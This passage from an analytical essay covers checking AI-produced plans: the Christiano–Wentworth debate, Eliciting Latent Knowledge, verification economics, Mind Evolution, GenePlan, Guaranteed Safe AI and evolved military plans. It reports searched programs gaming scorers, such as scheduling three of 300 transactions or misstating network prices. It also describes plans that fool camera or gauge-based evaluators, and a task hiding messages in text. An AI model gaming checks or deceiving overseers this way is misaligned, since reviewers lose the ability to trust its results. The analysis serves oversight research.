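These theorems concern exact answers in the worst case, but planners can often accept less. If someone runs a plan 10,000 times in a simulator, the share of successes will usually be within one percentage point of the true probability. The exact problem is hard partly because the threshold may be extremely close to that probability, but few planners need to distinguish a 70 per cent chance of success from one a billionth higher.

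Rare disasters are harder to find by simulation. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one instance of a failure that happens once in a million runs, a planner needs about three million runs. At a minute each, those runs would take a hundred machines three weeks for a single plan. This also assumes that the simulator's probabilities are correct.

### Christiano and Wentworth

The best-known dispute over the claim is between Paul Christiano, founder of the AI safety non-profit Alignment Research Center, and John Wentworth, another researcher in the field. Christiano hopes people can delegate much of the work of making AI safe to AI systems, which requires people to be able to recognise good work.

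In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth argued that citing NP to show that verification is easier than generation is circular, because NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. As a counterexample, he pointed out that anyone can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

Christiano replied that the person who asks for the work can reject unclear cases. If someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, a pile that is over the line by a tiny fraction of an inch would be very hard to judge, but they can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts can reject any program that does not obviously halt. Other readers added that in complexity theory a verifier checks a solution together with a proof, and that a proof that a program halts is easy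 to check. By this reasoning, a flood authority would reject any programme that its engineers cannot follow, or that comes without an argument they can check.

This is a good answer when the source of the candidates doesn't select them for passing the verifier. Wentworth replied that verification is hardest when something does. The verifier must then handle every possible input, including those that look clear but are wrong, and asking for another attempt gives the adversary another chance to fool it.

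An evolutionary search favors plans that reviewers overrate, even if nobody intends it to. If a rare flaw makes a plan look better to reviewers than any sound plan, a large enough search will find that plan and keep it, just as it would find plans that score too high because of a simulator bug.

Christiano accepted that an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while a defender has to inspect everything, but he argued that people can usually confirm a flaw once someone shows it to them. They could therefore use other AI systems to look for flaws, which is also the idea behind debate between AIs. Another reader objected that confirming one flaw does not rule out others, so reviewers who fix each problem an AI reports still do not know when to stop.

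Complexity theory has the same asymmetry. One example proves that a flaw exists, but proving that none exists can require searching every case. Many of the things an authority wants to know about a plan are of this harder type, such as that no two contracts conflict or that no plausible storm overwhelms the pumps. Another is whether the goal can still be reached after the first three years of works. This is Bylander's problem with a new starting point, so checking part of a plan can be as hard as planning.

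Wentworth also argued that people would rarely notice failures of verification even if they were common, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that they are rare. This is a reasonable warning, but it makes his position hard to test. He cited the unreliability of juries as indirect evidence that ordinary people cannot always confirm a flaw when a lawyer points it out. A reader replied that juries could be unreliable for other reasons.

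In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traced most of his disagreements with Christiano to whether checking work is easier than producing it. He claimed that most of the goods in his house have defects he didn't notice when he bought them, but which would have been worth paying to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix what buyers do not notice, and he expects AI systems that do people's work to produce similar results. One reader answered that learning more about popular products had mostly revealed merits and clever ideas, and that a buyer with little time for research can still gain from a purchase that a thorough study would criticise.

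Several of Wentworth's examples in the discussion apply directly to plans. He could not write down a test for whether a refrigerator is the best one for him, because he does not know his own long-term values well enough. A reader pointed out that nobody can state this problem as a computation, so it is not hard in the sense of complexity theory. A software buyer could in principle use formal verification, but Wentworth thinks stating the requirements precisely often takes as much work as writing the program.

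He also described a product that works only if all 100 people who build it do their parts correctly. If it fails, none of them can tell whether they were at fault. For example, if each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake, the product fails 63 per cent of the time, and learning that it failed raises the chance that any particular person made a mistake from 1 per cent to only 1.6 per cent. So carrying out a large plan can show that it was bad without showing which part to change.

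How much this matters depends on what reviewers do when they cannot judge something. One reader observed that an unsure reviewer can reject the work or ask for an explanation, and that the danger comes from work the reviewer wrongly feels sure about. Christiano's policy of sending back unclear plans reduces the harm when reviewers are unsure, but it also loses good plans that nobody can understand. It does not prevent confident mistakes, which the false-positive rate measures. The two men mostly disagree about how common those mistakes are, and the examples of the halting program and the pile of sand cannot settle that.

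### Conditions that make a task easy to verify

A more practical approach is to ask which features make a task easy to verify. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, begins by observing that tasks vary widely in how long they take to check compared with how long they take to solve. A Sudoku takes far longer to solve than to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum. Proposing a new diet takes seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years.

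Wei then lists five conditions under which an AI system can readily learn a task: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes a few seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely follow the quality of the solution, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. He predicts that AI will solve every solvable problem that meets all five, and cites the geometric puzzles that AlphaEvolve worked on as examples.

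A flood programme fails most of the conditions on this list if the authority checks it by building it and waiting. Upstream and downstream towns disagree about what they want, the test takes ten years, the authority can try only one programme, and a run of dry weather can make a poor programme look good. Only the last condition holds, since the authority can rank results by damage and cost.

A simulator lets the authority run many tests at once, and a learned predictor makes each test fast. How well the results reflect the plan's quality then depends on the accuracy of the simulator or predictor. Fast, parallel, graded checks let a search raise scores quickly even when the checks are inaccurate, so if a task meets all of Wei's conditions except accuracy, the search will quickly find plans that exploit the evaluator.

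Wei notes that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance. An authority could assemble a library of past storms and require every programme to withstand them. Experts would then do this work once for all 800 candidates instead of repeating it for each one. But the tests have to be thorough. In the programming experiments of Stroebl and colleagues, a program that mishandled decimals passed a test set that contained only whole numbers.

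### Predicted outcomes that look right

Instead of reading a plan, reviewers can look at what a world model predicts it would achieve. In 2021, the Alignment Research Center described a problem with this approach that it called Eliciting Latent Knowledge. Its main example is a vault that holds a diamond. A trained model predicts what the vault's cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and a search looks for a sequence after which the diamond still appears on camera.

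Some sequences would keep the diamond safe. Others might let a thief take it and place a convincing image in front of the camera. The predicted video looks the same in both cases, so a reviewer would approve either. However, to predict the video accurately, the model may have to compute that the thief takes the diamond. If so, the information the reviewer needs is already in the model's internal state, in a form people cannot read.

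One possible remedy is to train a second component, a reporter, to answer questions about this internal state, using cases where people know the right answers. Two very different reporters would pass this training, one that translates what the model's internal state represents and one that works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. They give the same answers whenever the person is right, which includes every training case with a correct label, and differ only when the video would fool the person. Training alone therefore doesn't ensure that the reporter translates the internal state.

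The researchers considered many ways to favour the translating reporter, and for each one they could describe a situation in which it would fail. They were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so their counterexamples show that failure is possible but are little evidence of how often it would happen.

The problem does not arise in the same form for a hand-built flood simulator, because its programmers included an explicit variable for the water level in each street, which a reviewer can look up. It would arise for a model trained to predict readings from river gauges. A search might find a plan that diverts water around the gauges and into the town. The predicted readings would look excellent, and studying them further would not reveal that the town would flood.

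### Verification costs in an economy

Suppose that producing work keeps getting cheaper and checking it does not. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built a mathematical model of this situation. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. They number tasks from 0 to 1 in order of how hard they are to automate, and give each task i two costs. In the simple version of the model, these are

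cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w · t(i) / S

K combines computing power with the knowledge available to AI systems, and w is the wage. The feedback time t(i) is how long it takes to learn the truth about a result, which may be milliseconds for a programming error and years for an investment. S is the verifier's experience. Firms automate a task when automation costs less than the wage, and they can afford to verify it when verification costs less than a budget B.

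Firms automate a share wK of tasks, up to a maximum of 1, so the share rises to 100 per cent as computing, K, grows. The cost to verify does not depend on K, so the share of tasks that people can afford to verify does not rise with it. Suppose that people can afford to verify 40 per cent of tasks, spread evenly over easy and hard ones. The share of all tasks that are automated and unverified is then 30 per cent when firms have automated half of all tasks, and 60 per cent when they have automated everything.

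Checking a long-term plan is not easier than producing it, because a result that takes ten years to emerge costs ten times as much to verify as one that takes a year. Experienced people verify faster but charge more. An expert who works twice as fast for three times the wage makes verification 50 per cent more expensive.

Catalini and colleagues conclude that firms will deploy a growing amount of AI work that nobody has checked. They measure the harm as (1 − τ)(1 − s)L, where L is the amount of AI labour that firms deploy, s is the share of it that people can verify, and τ is how closely the AI systems follow human intentions. The harm is zero if people can verify all the work or if the systems follow human intentions perfectly.

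The result depends most on the assumption that computing does not reduce the cost to verify, which is partly true by definition. Once a machine can measure something, such as whether a program passes a test, Catalini and colleagues count checking it as execution instead of verification, so only the checks that stay expensive count as verification. They also argue that AI systems verify other AI systems poorly because they share blind spots, and they model this as a large penalty whose size they assume. If AI tools made human verifiers faster at the same rate as they made production cheaper, the gap would not have to grow. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that better tools could narrow it.

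They also assume that the effort needed to verify a plan is proportional to the feedback time. This fits a venture capitalist who stays responsible for an investment until it pays off, but not plans that can be checked without carrying them out. For example, a program can confirm a Hanoi solution before anyone moves a disc. The assumption fits a ten-year flood programme only in part, because the authority can check the budget today but not the effects on flooding.

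The supply of experienced verifiers may also shrink. In the model, people gain experience through routine work or deliberate practice and lose it over time, so automating the routine work leaves fewer people who can verify plans. This makes the shortage worse, but the unverified share grows even if experience stays constant.

Finally, the model assumes that firms deploy AI whenever it is cheaper than a person, whether or not they can afford to check its work. That is rational for a firm if most of the harm falls on others or comes much later. Catalini and colleagues take the wage and the verification budget as given, and suggest that liability rules could raise the budget by making firms pay for the damage they cause. Public authorities have a similar problem, because officials who approve a ten-year programme may leave before anyone learns whether it works.

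## Experiments with plans that a program can check exactly

Verification takes little effort when a program can check a plan before anyone carries it out. Such problems also allow clean experiments. If the checker tests every condition that defines success and makes no mistakes, a higher success rate must come from better plans, not from a flaw in the evaluator.

### Plan validators

Researchers often state such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file lists the types of object, the facts that can be true of them, and the actions with their preconditions and effects. *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a trader who can deposit a resource in an inventory only while carrying the resource and standing at the inventory's location. A problem file lists the objects in one case, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal.

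VAL, a validator written by Richard Howey and Derek Long, checks a plan against both files. If a precondition doesn't hold, VAL reports which action failed and why. This is more useful to a search than a pass or fail result, because it shows which part of a long plan to change.

In 2024 Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, proposed pairing language models with checkers of this kind. He argued that the models could not plan reliably or check their own plans, but were good at suggesting candidates. In his design, LLM-Modulo, a model drafts a plan and a set of outside critics examines it. Exact checkers test the hard constraints, and language models can assess matters such as style. If a critic finds a problem, the program adds it to the prompt and the model drafts another plan. Any plan that passes satisfies the hard constraints, however unreliable the model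 is, but the model may never produce one that passes.

In other designs, the language model translates a request into PDDL and a conventional solver does the planning. The solver's plan is valid for the translated problem, which may differ from the one the person had in mind. Murray and colleagues note that these designs often need an expert to correct the translation.

### Mind Evolution

Mind Evolution, which Lee and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in January 2025, extends the loop of drafting and criticism to a population of plans. A program parses each prose plan, scores it, and describes its faults in words, such as two meetings that clash. A language model then acts first as a critic, interpreting the faults and suggesting corrections, and then as an author, writing one revised plan.

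Each conversation between critic and author produces four plans, one after another. About one conversation in six starts with no parent plans, and the rest start with one to five. In each generation, the program runs five conversations on each of four islands, which produces 80 plans, for a total of 800 over ten generations. Every third generation, the language model picks five plans from the top 15 that are good and unlike one another, and the program refills the two weakest islands with them.

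Lee and colleagues tested the method on three sets of problems. In TravelPlanner, the task is to write an itinerary that fits a budget and a traveller's preferences. In Trip Planning, it is to find an order in which to visit up to ten cities using only direct flights. In Meeting Planning, it is to schedule meetings with as many people as possible, given where and when each is free. They compared evolution with a single attempt, with up to 800 independent attempts, and with ten drafts, each revised by the critic and author for up to 80 turns. All four methods used Gemini 1.5 Flash, and all but the single attempt used the same checker.

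| Method | TravelPlanner | Trip Planning | Meeting Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5.6% | 20.6% | 20.8% |
| Best of up to 800 | 55.6% | 77.2% | 69.4% |
| Ten drafts, revised repeatedly | 82.8% | 74.4% | 62.0% |
| Evolution | 95.6% | 96.2% | 85.0% |

The gap between 55.6 and 95.6 per cent on TravelPlanner overstates what evolution adds. The checker enforces some rules the problem statement leaves out, such as that a traveller must return home and may not visit the same restaurant twice. A model can learn these rules from the written feedback, but independent attempts receive none. Lee and colleagues suspect that this explains the poor result for independent sampling. Evolution also beat repeated revision, which does use the feedback, by 13 points on TravelPlanner and by more than 20 on the other two sets.

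They also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. On TravelPlanner, evolution solved 46.1 per cent of problems without the critic, the written feedback, the task-specific instructions or the model's choice of plans for refilling islands. Independent sampling solved more with the same maximum number of candidates, so selection and recombination alone seem not to have helped. Adding the critic raised the rate to 71.1 per cent. Then adding the task-specific instructions raised it to 76.1, the written feedback to 91.1, and the model's choice of plans to 95.6. The critic and the feedback account for most of the rise, though the order of the additions affects how much credit each one gets.

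On the Trip Planning problems with ten cities, the search solved 87.5 per cent with four islands and 77.4 per cent with a single large population. It solved 82.5 per cent with five long generations, 87.5 per cent with ten shorter ones and 85.0 per cent with thirteen even shorter ones. If the 320 validation problems are spread evenly over the eight trip lengths, only 40 of them have ten cities, so each counts for 2.5 percentage points. These results are therefore modest evidence for using islands and very weak evidence on how to divide the budget into generations.

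These benchmarks leave little room to measure improvement in methods that can consult a checker. Lee and colleagues solved 999 of TravelPlanner's 1,000 test problems and 98.2 per cent of the Meeting Planning ones after passing the remaining unsolved problems to the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Another team had already reached 97.0 per cent on TravelPlanner's test problems by having GPT-4 translate each one for a formal solver. The single-attempt rates come from 2024 models, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do without a checker.

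Lee and colleagues also built StegPoet, a task that is hard to state formally but easy to check. The model must hide a sequence of numbers in a poem, story or essay by replacing each number with a code word, and must keep the code words a set average distance apart. Independent sampling solved 1 of 101 problems and evolution solved 47, or 88 with help from the larger model. A program can decode the message and count the words, but these checks don't show whether the poem is any good, just as checking a flood programme's budget doesn't show whether the programme keeps the town dry.

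### GenePlan

Mind Evolution produces a separate plan for each problem, so a reviewer has to start again each time. GenePlan, which Murray and colleagues at J.P. Morgan published in March 2026, evolves a short Python program that produces plans for a family of problems. A reviewer can read the program instead of the plans, much as a person can understand the rule for solving the Towers of Hanoi without reading a million moves.

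The search keeps a population of ten programs and adds ten more in each of ten generations. It runs every program on five to ten training problems, and a validator checks each plan. A program's score is the average number of actions in its plans, with a large penalty for each problem it fails to solve. The next prompt contains the parent programs, their scores, and any errors the validator found. GPT-4o then writes a new program that combines and alters the parent programs.

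Murray and colleagues tested the best program from each search on 30 new problems in each of eight domains, such as ferrying cars between islands. They scored each plan by dividing the length of the shortest plan found by any method by the plan's own length, and gave unsolved problems zero. The evolved programs averaged 0.91. Fast Downward, a leading conventional planner, averaged 0.93 when given half an hour per problem, and programs that GPT-4o wrote through chain-of-thought prompting, without evolution, averaged 0.64. Each search cost $1.82 on average and took about 11 minutes, after which the program needed half a second per problem. Including the search, the evolved program took less total time than Fast Downward from the second problem onwards in the trading domain, but only after 355 problems in a hiking domain where Fast Downward needed three seconds per problem.

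The search needed the validator's scores. When every program received the same score regardless of its plans, the average fell to about 0.56, lower than without evolution. The names in the domain file mattered even more. Murray and colleagues replaced words such as "deposit" with labels such as "action1", which makes no difference to a validator, and the search then produced no program that solved any test problem. The language model was evidently relying on the meanings of the words. A strategic plan in an unfamiliar setting might give it less information to use.

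The method also needs a family of problems with a simple common strategy. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing stones through a warehouse, has no such strategy, because one careless push can leave a stone permanently stuck in a corner. GenePlan attempted a general search algorithm instead. The algorithm solved none of the Sokoban problems, while Fast Downward solved most of them. This fits Bäckström and Jonsson's proof that many long plans have no short description.

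Murray and colleagues call the evolved programs interpretable, but their experiments measured the quality of the plans, not whether people understood the programs. Success on 30 test problems also doesn't prove that a program works on all others. The validator limits the harm from hidden faults by checking each plan before anyone uses it. If a fault makes a plan invalid, the validator rejects it and the user is left without a plan.

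### Evolution against independent sampling at equal cost

In the October 2026 comparison by Oved and colleagues, most of evolution's lead disappeared at equal token budgets because each of its candidates used many more tokens. An evolutionary prompt contains the program under revision and part of the archive, so one candidate used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens. An independent attempt needs only the task description and used between 4,000 and 6,000.

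Mind Evolution does better on this test than its design would suggest. On TravelPlanner, it used 3.3 million tokens per problem, against 4.9 million for independent sampling, partly because it found a valid plan sooner and stopped. It used more tokens than independent sampling on Trip Planning (1.7 million against 0.8 million) and Meeting Planning (5.8 million against 4.3 million). With the same number of tokens as Mind Evolution, independent sampling could have made about a third more attempts on Meeting Planning and about twice as many on Trip Planning. To catch up, it would have had to gain 16 points from the extra attempts on Meeting Planning, which seems unlikely, and 19 points on Trip Planning, which is harder to judge.

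Murray and colleagues did not run this type of comparison for GenePlan. A search produces about 100 programs, so the natural control would be to have GPT-4o write programs independently until the cost reached the same $1.82, then use the validator to pick the best. Some of the rise from 0.64 to 0.91 may come from choosing among many programs rather than evolving them.

Evolution's lead also depends on the language model. With GPT-5 mini, which Oved and colleagues used for their main results, the lead averaged 7 per cent at equal tokens. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, on three of the same five tasks, it averaged 30 per cent. On one of those three, planning how to broadcast data between cloud providers, the lead rose from almost nothing to between 53 and 59 per cent. They also note that independent sampling had levelled off by the end of the comparison while evolution was still improving, so a larger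 budget would probably have favoured evolution. The finding is a good reason to include independent sampling as a control, but it doesn't justify assuming that evolution would lose.

Their audit of the winning programs found that some had exploited gaps in the scoring. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions, and the best program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three. The scorer measured speed correctly but did not check whether the schedule was complete. In one run, the 69 highest-ranked distinct programs all used this trick. When Oved and colleagues required all 300 transactions, the search method's lead fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02. In the broadcasting task, the simulator calculated each plan's cost from network data that the plan itself supplied, so a plan could lower its cost by misstating prices. Running these programs again reproduced the false cost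 exactly, and only a comparison with the real network data exposed it. The audit found no such cases in the two geometry tasks, whose checkers tested the output fully.

It is easy to notice that 297 transactions are missing, but an omission in the requirements for a ten-year programme could be much harder to spot.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and the Open Agency Architecture

Some researchers want to extend exact checking to actions in the real world. In December 2022, David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, proposed the Open Agency Architecture, which is related to Eric Drexler's open agency model. In Dalrymple's design, people and AI systems build a formal world model and record what the people affected want. AI systems then search for plans within that model, and others carry out the chosen plan under supervision. Human representatives decide which options to consider, and when their interests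 conflict, a bargaining procedure chooses among the plans.

Dalrymple's early code for two parties used Nash bargaining, which multiplies the parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement and picks the plan with the highest product. If one flood programme gives an upstream district a gain of 6 and a downstream town a gain of 2, the product is 12. A programme that gives each of them a gain of 4 has a product of 16, so Nash bargaining would pick it.

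*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider family of designs with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system or its output meets the specification according to the world model. The plan could come from an evolutionary search, because the check does not depend on how the AI system arrived at the plan or whether anyone understands the system.

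They argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence, because testers can miss serious failures and conditions change after the test. For comparison, they cite bridges built in the 1870s, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade. A deeper theory of engineering later brought the collapse rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

The components vary in rigor. In the weakest versions, the world model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, and human judges replace the specification. Stronger versions use causal models that experts have fully audited, or models proved consistent with the laws of physics. The strongest specification would encode everything people want in every situation. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a system may combine strong models of its machinery with weaker models of society.

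Unlike the scores in earlier sections, a safety specification must also be possible to satisfy completely. A search can stop at the first plan that meets the specification, so it has less opportunity to find flaws in the world model than a search for the highest score.

### The objection that the difficulty moves into the model

A proof about a model applies to the world only if the model is right. Andrew Dickson, one of the critics, gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had verified that its onboard software would run as designed, but not that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the software. A proof that a flood programme keeps the town dry would also depend on what the model assumes about storms, pumps and contractors.

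Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe over n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. When ε is 1 per cent, this minimum probability is about 90 per cent for ten yearly steps, but only about 30 per cent for 120 monthly ones.

The value of ε also has to be right for the plan that the search chose. Engineers might find that the model is wrong 1 per cent of the time on ordinary programmes. But a search through thousands of programmes can favour those that pass because of the model's errors, and ε would be higher for these. The guarantee would then be too optimistic, even though the proof was correct.

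*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, argues that the model need not be exact. It can be a sound overapproximation, which allows for everything that could really happen and perhaps more. Such a model might specify only that the river will stay below six metres and that a contractor will finish within 10 to 30 months. A verified plan has to work in every case within those limits.

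This would stop a search from exploiting the model, provided that the limits contain the true values. But someone has to choose the limits. If they are too narrow, the guarantee is false, and if they are too wide, no plan passes. Engineers can often show that a wall withstands six metres of water, but the proof assumes that the river won't rise above six metres, which is much harder to show in a changing climate.

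Human behaviour is probably the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of it that is both accurate and understandable, and suggest listing possible behaviours and requiring a plan to be safe under all of them. For the flood programme, that could mean allowing for anything the upstream districts might build, which would rule out many good plans. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, and another called the claim that useful overapproximations are feasible "risible".

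Dalrymple and colleagues have two broader replies. First, they argue that an AI system dangerous enough to need such guarantees could carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate world models must be possible. But the system's own model might be in a form that people can't inspect, which is the problem of Eliciting Latent Knowledge. Second, they argue that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. That helps because a reviewer can dispute a written limit of six metres. But the limit could still be wrong, and a proof may lead people to trust it too much.

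Proponents also suggest monitoring the world while the plan runs and switching to a cautious fallback if observations depart from the model. People can also limit each guarantee to a short period and renew it. This approach suits a power grid controller, which can return to a safe setting within seconds, but a half-built tidal barrier may have no safe setting to return to.

The largest attempt to apply these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in 2024 under Dalrymple. It aimed to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in business and safety-critical settings, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the programme had dropped its plan to fund a team developing specialised AI for this workflow,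 because he expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the abilities needed soon. He named a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a first demonstration.

In May 2026 the programme's new director, Ammann, added in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million to tools for modelling and proof, and its applications now begin with cybersecurity. ARIA attributes the change to rapid AI progress and not to a failure of world modelling. Still, exact checking already works best on software, because the code is itself a formal object and a proof can cover every input. Ammann expects that as proofs become easy to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People would have to review those themselves, and the programme is looking for tools that would show them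 edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

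## Experiments with strategies evolved in simulators and learned models

No validator can test a plan against storms, epidemics or an enemy, so searches for such plans score candidates in simulation. Much of the early work was on battle plans, partly because armed forces already had combat simulators.

### FOX-GA

Military staffs call a candidate plan a course of action. In the late 1990s, Schlabach, Hayes and Goldberg developed a program that evolves courses of action for US Army staffs at brigade level and below. In *FOX-GA*, Hayes and Schlabach describe a 1998 version that plans an attack by a mechanised brigade on an enemy battalion. Each plan is a 36-bit string that assigns units to routes and sets other choices, such as which unit has priority and how to use the reserve. About 45 billion of these strings are valid plans.

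A plan does not list every move, so the simulator applies rules from military doctrine to decide what each unit does as the battle develops. It reduces the terrain to a small grid of choke points, where opposing units fight if they meet. It calculates losses from the ratio of forces, using a method based on historical studies of combat. Hayes and Schlabach put about 95 per cent of the programming effort into this simulator.

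A detailed training simulator may need several hours for one battle, while FOX-GA simulates 300 battles per second. It tests every plan against the same six scripted enemy plans, so it scores 3,000 plans a minute. A staff needs 10 to 15 minutes to work through one plan against one enemy plan by hand, so it would need 3,000 to 4,500 hours to match one minute of the program's work.

Hayes and Schlabach concluded that rough assessments were good enough and that a highly accurate simulation would probably have been counterproductive. Their standard was whether officers found the resulting plans reasonable. This is sensible for a tool that proposes options, but meeting the standard doesn't show that the plans would win. Officers could also make the same errors as the simulator, since both rely on the same doctrine.

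FOX-GA scores a plan by its average over the six battles, which can hide a very poor result against one enemy plan. Suppose one plan scores 90 against five of the enemy plans and 0 against the sixth, while another scores 70 against all six. The first has the higher average, 75, so FOX-GA would rank it higher. The second would do better on the robustness measure that Whitacre and colleagues use, with a success threshold of 60 and all six enemy plans equally likely. If the enemy learned that the brigade had chosen the first plan, it could use its sixth plan and reduce the brigade's score to 0.

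The officers wanted options that differed in ways they cared about. Some algorithms find their own groups of similar solutions and keep a few from each. Hayes and Schlabach worried that officers would not recognise such groups, so they grouped plans by the arrangement of units across the routes of attack, as officers already did. When two parent plans produce two children, the program keeps the best of the four and then the best remaining plan that has a different arrangement.

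In tests using the same wargame, random sampling did far worse than both FOX-GA and hill climbing from random starting points. Hill climbing found plans with 45 different arrangements, compared with 23 for FOX-GA, but FOX-GA's plans scored higher within any given arrangement. FOX-GA shows the user 10 to 20 plans, and the user picks three to five to develop further. A detailed evaluation with users was still to come in 1998, so the evidence was the program's speed, its scores in its own wargame and favourable reactions at demonstrations.

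Kewley and Embrechts (2002), in *Computational military tactical planning system*, evolved plans in a combat simulation that included chance events, and scored them using a commander's stated preferences among battle outcomes. Evolving the enemy's plans alongside the commander's, a method called co-evolution, improved the results. With enough time, the evolved plans performed significantly better on average than plans by experienced officers. This comparison was probably scored in the same simulation, which would have favored the evolved plans because the search had tuned them to it.

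Another way to limit the damage from a poor model is to plan over short periods. *Evolving Command, Control, Communications, Computers, and Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance (C4ISR) Decisions* (Porto and Fogel, 2002) describes earlier work with ModSAF, a US military simulator. The program paused the simulated battle, took a snapshot, predicted the enemy's next moves and evolved plans for the near future. The battle then resumed with the best plan, and the cycle repeated, so the predictions had to be right only until the next pause. A flood authority can similarly revise a ten-year programme every year, but it can't undo the decision to build an embankment once the embankment is there.

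### The TEMPO budgeting game

The game TEMPO is closer to strategic planning than a single battle is. General Electric's TEMPO think tank created it in the 1960s to train US defence officials in budgeting, and more than 20,000 students have played it. Each year in the game, two sides divide limited budgets between buying and operating several types of offensive and defensive weapons. They can also buy intelligence about the opponent, or counter-intelligence to spoil the opponent's information. Each side's score is the offensive strength that the opponent's matching defences fail to cancel. Nobody knows a feasible way to compute the best play.

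Johnson, Melich and colleagues (2005), in *Coevolutionary Optimization of Fuzzy Logic Intelligence for Strategic Decision Support*, evolved players for this game. A first, simplified version used a population of 12,000 small programs over 100 generations and produced a strategy they called "dumb, but not crazy". In the full version, each player was a set of readable rules, such as one that gave a defensive weapon a low value when war was unlikely. Two populations of 200 players competed against each other, and each player took part in about 400 games per generation. The first runs took two weeks on one processor.

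The evolved players usually won their first games against people. Many students on a course for defence managers needed three or four attempts to get a result they were willing to submit for grading. An economist who knew the game beat one player by a small margin on his first try, after long effort, and credited the player with all sorts of sophisticated motives. He was dismayed to learn that it consisted of three rules. Even those were hard to interpret. In print, two of them assigned a "low" value to a weapon, but the word stood for very different numbers in each, and one in effect recommended buying.

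The players hardly ever bought intelligence. People usually buy it and use it well, and Johnson and colleagues could not explain why the players did not. One possible cause was the scoring, which rewarded wins but penalized every rule. With their settings, the penalty for one rule equaled that for losing one game in a hundred. A win rate measured over 400 games has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the search could not reliably detect a rule that improved results by one or two points. Rules about intelligence that helped only slightly may have died out for this reason.

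That is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Johnson and colleagues lowered the charge for rules, made the information more precise, gave one side a smaller budget and delayed its access to weapons, and made intelligence almost free. Some players then evolved rules that placed a high value on intelligence. In a long run with 12 types of weapon, a population of 2,500 and more than 17,000 generations, one such player still never bought intelligence when it played against a person.

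The evolved rules had no memory of earlier years, which limits what a player can do with information. Opponents also changed from game to game during evolution, whereas a person who plays the same machine repeatedly can study its habits. It may also be that no opponent in the population punished ignorance; if so, intelligence could not have improved a player's score. Avery, Greenwood and Michalewicz later proposed another way of representing intelligence in the game, aiming for a computer player to learn the importance of data about its opponent.

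People who kept playing against the evolved rules found their weaknesses. The player from the long run split its money equally among the offensive types and equally among the defensive types. Another economist matched this for several rounds, then concentrated his money on one offensive type and won by roughly the excess. By the end of the project, several members of the team could usually beat the evolved rules.

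Winning against the current opponents is also poor evidence of progress. With three types of weapon, a player who buys offence A and defence B beats a second who buys offence B and defence C. The second beats a third who buys offence C and defence A, and the third beats the first. Two populations can keep cycling through such strategies without getting better. Johnson and colleagues therefore also tested their best players against a fixed opponent that bought the most effective weapons for the money, and did not use these results for selection. Evolved players usually beat it more than half the time within about a hundred generations.

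### Simulated courses of action since 2024

Language models can now draft courses of action directly. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave excerpts from military doctrine to a model from the GPT-4 family, which produced plans within seconds. They then ran the plans in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. The system did not evolve a population of plans, but a person could ask it for changes. Goecks and Waytowich report that its plans were better than those of a human expert and systems trained by reinforcement learning. The enemy was the game's standard computer player, which mostly held fixed positions at three river crossings. The score gave 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed, so it favoured plans that rushed across.

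The Swedish Defence Research Agency still uses a genetic algorithm. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that places up to 16 platoons in 14 areas of a peninsula north-east of Stockholm to stop an enemy battalion. Ten platoons can be placed in about 290 billion ways. The search starts with 256 placements, spread evenly over the possibilities by a statistical design. It then creates new ones, about 40 per cent of them by moving a single platoon, usually to a nearby area, and the rest by crossover and mutation. It evaluates about 4,500 placements in under eight minutes on twelve processor cores.

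In this simulation, seven platoons were enough to stop the enemy's sixteen. The result depends heavily on how the enemy behaves. Its platoons follow routes and timings recorded in a simulated exercise from 2003 and keep to them however the battle goes. The simulation also ignores terrain and weather when calculating combat outcomes. The best plan with seven platoons puts five of them in one area on the enemy's path. An enemy that could change its route after the first engagement might avoid them, but the search did not test plans against such an enemy.

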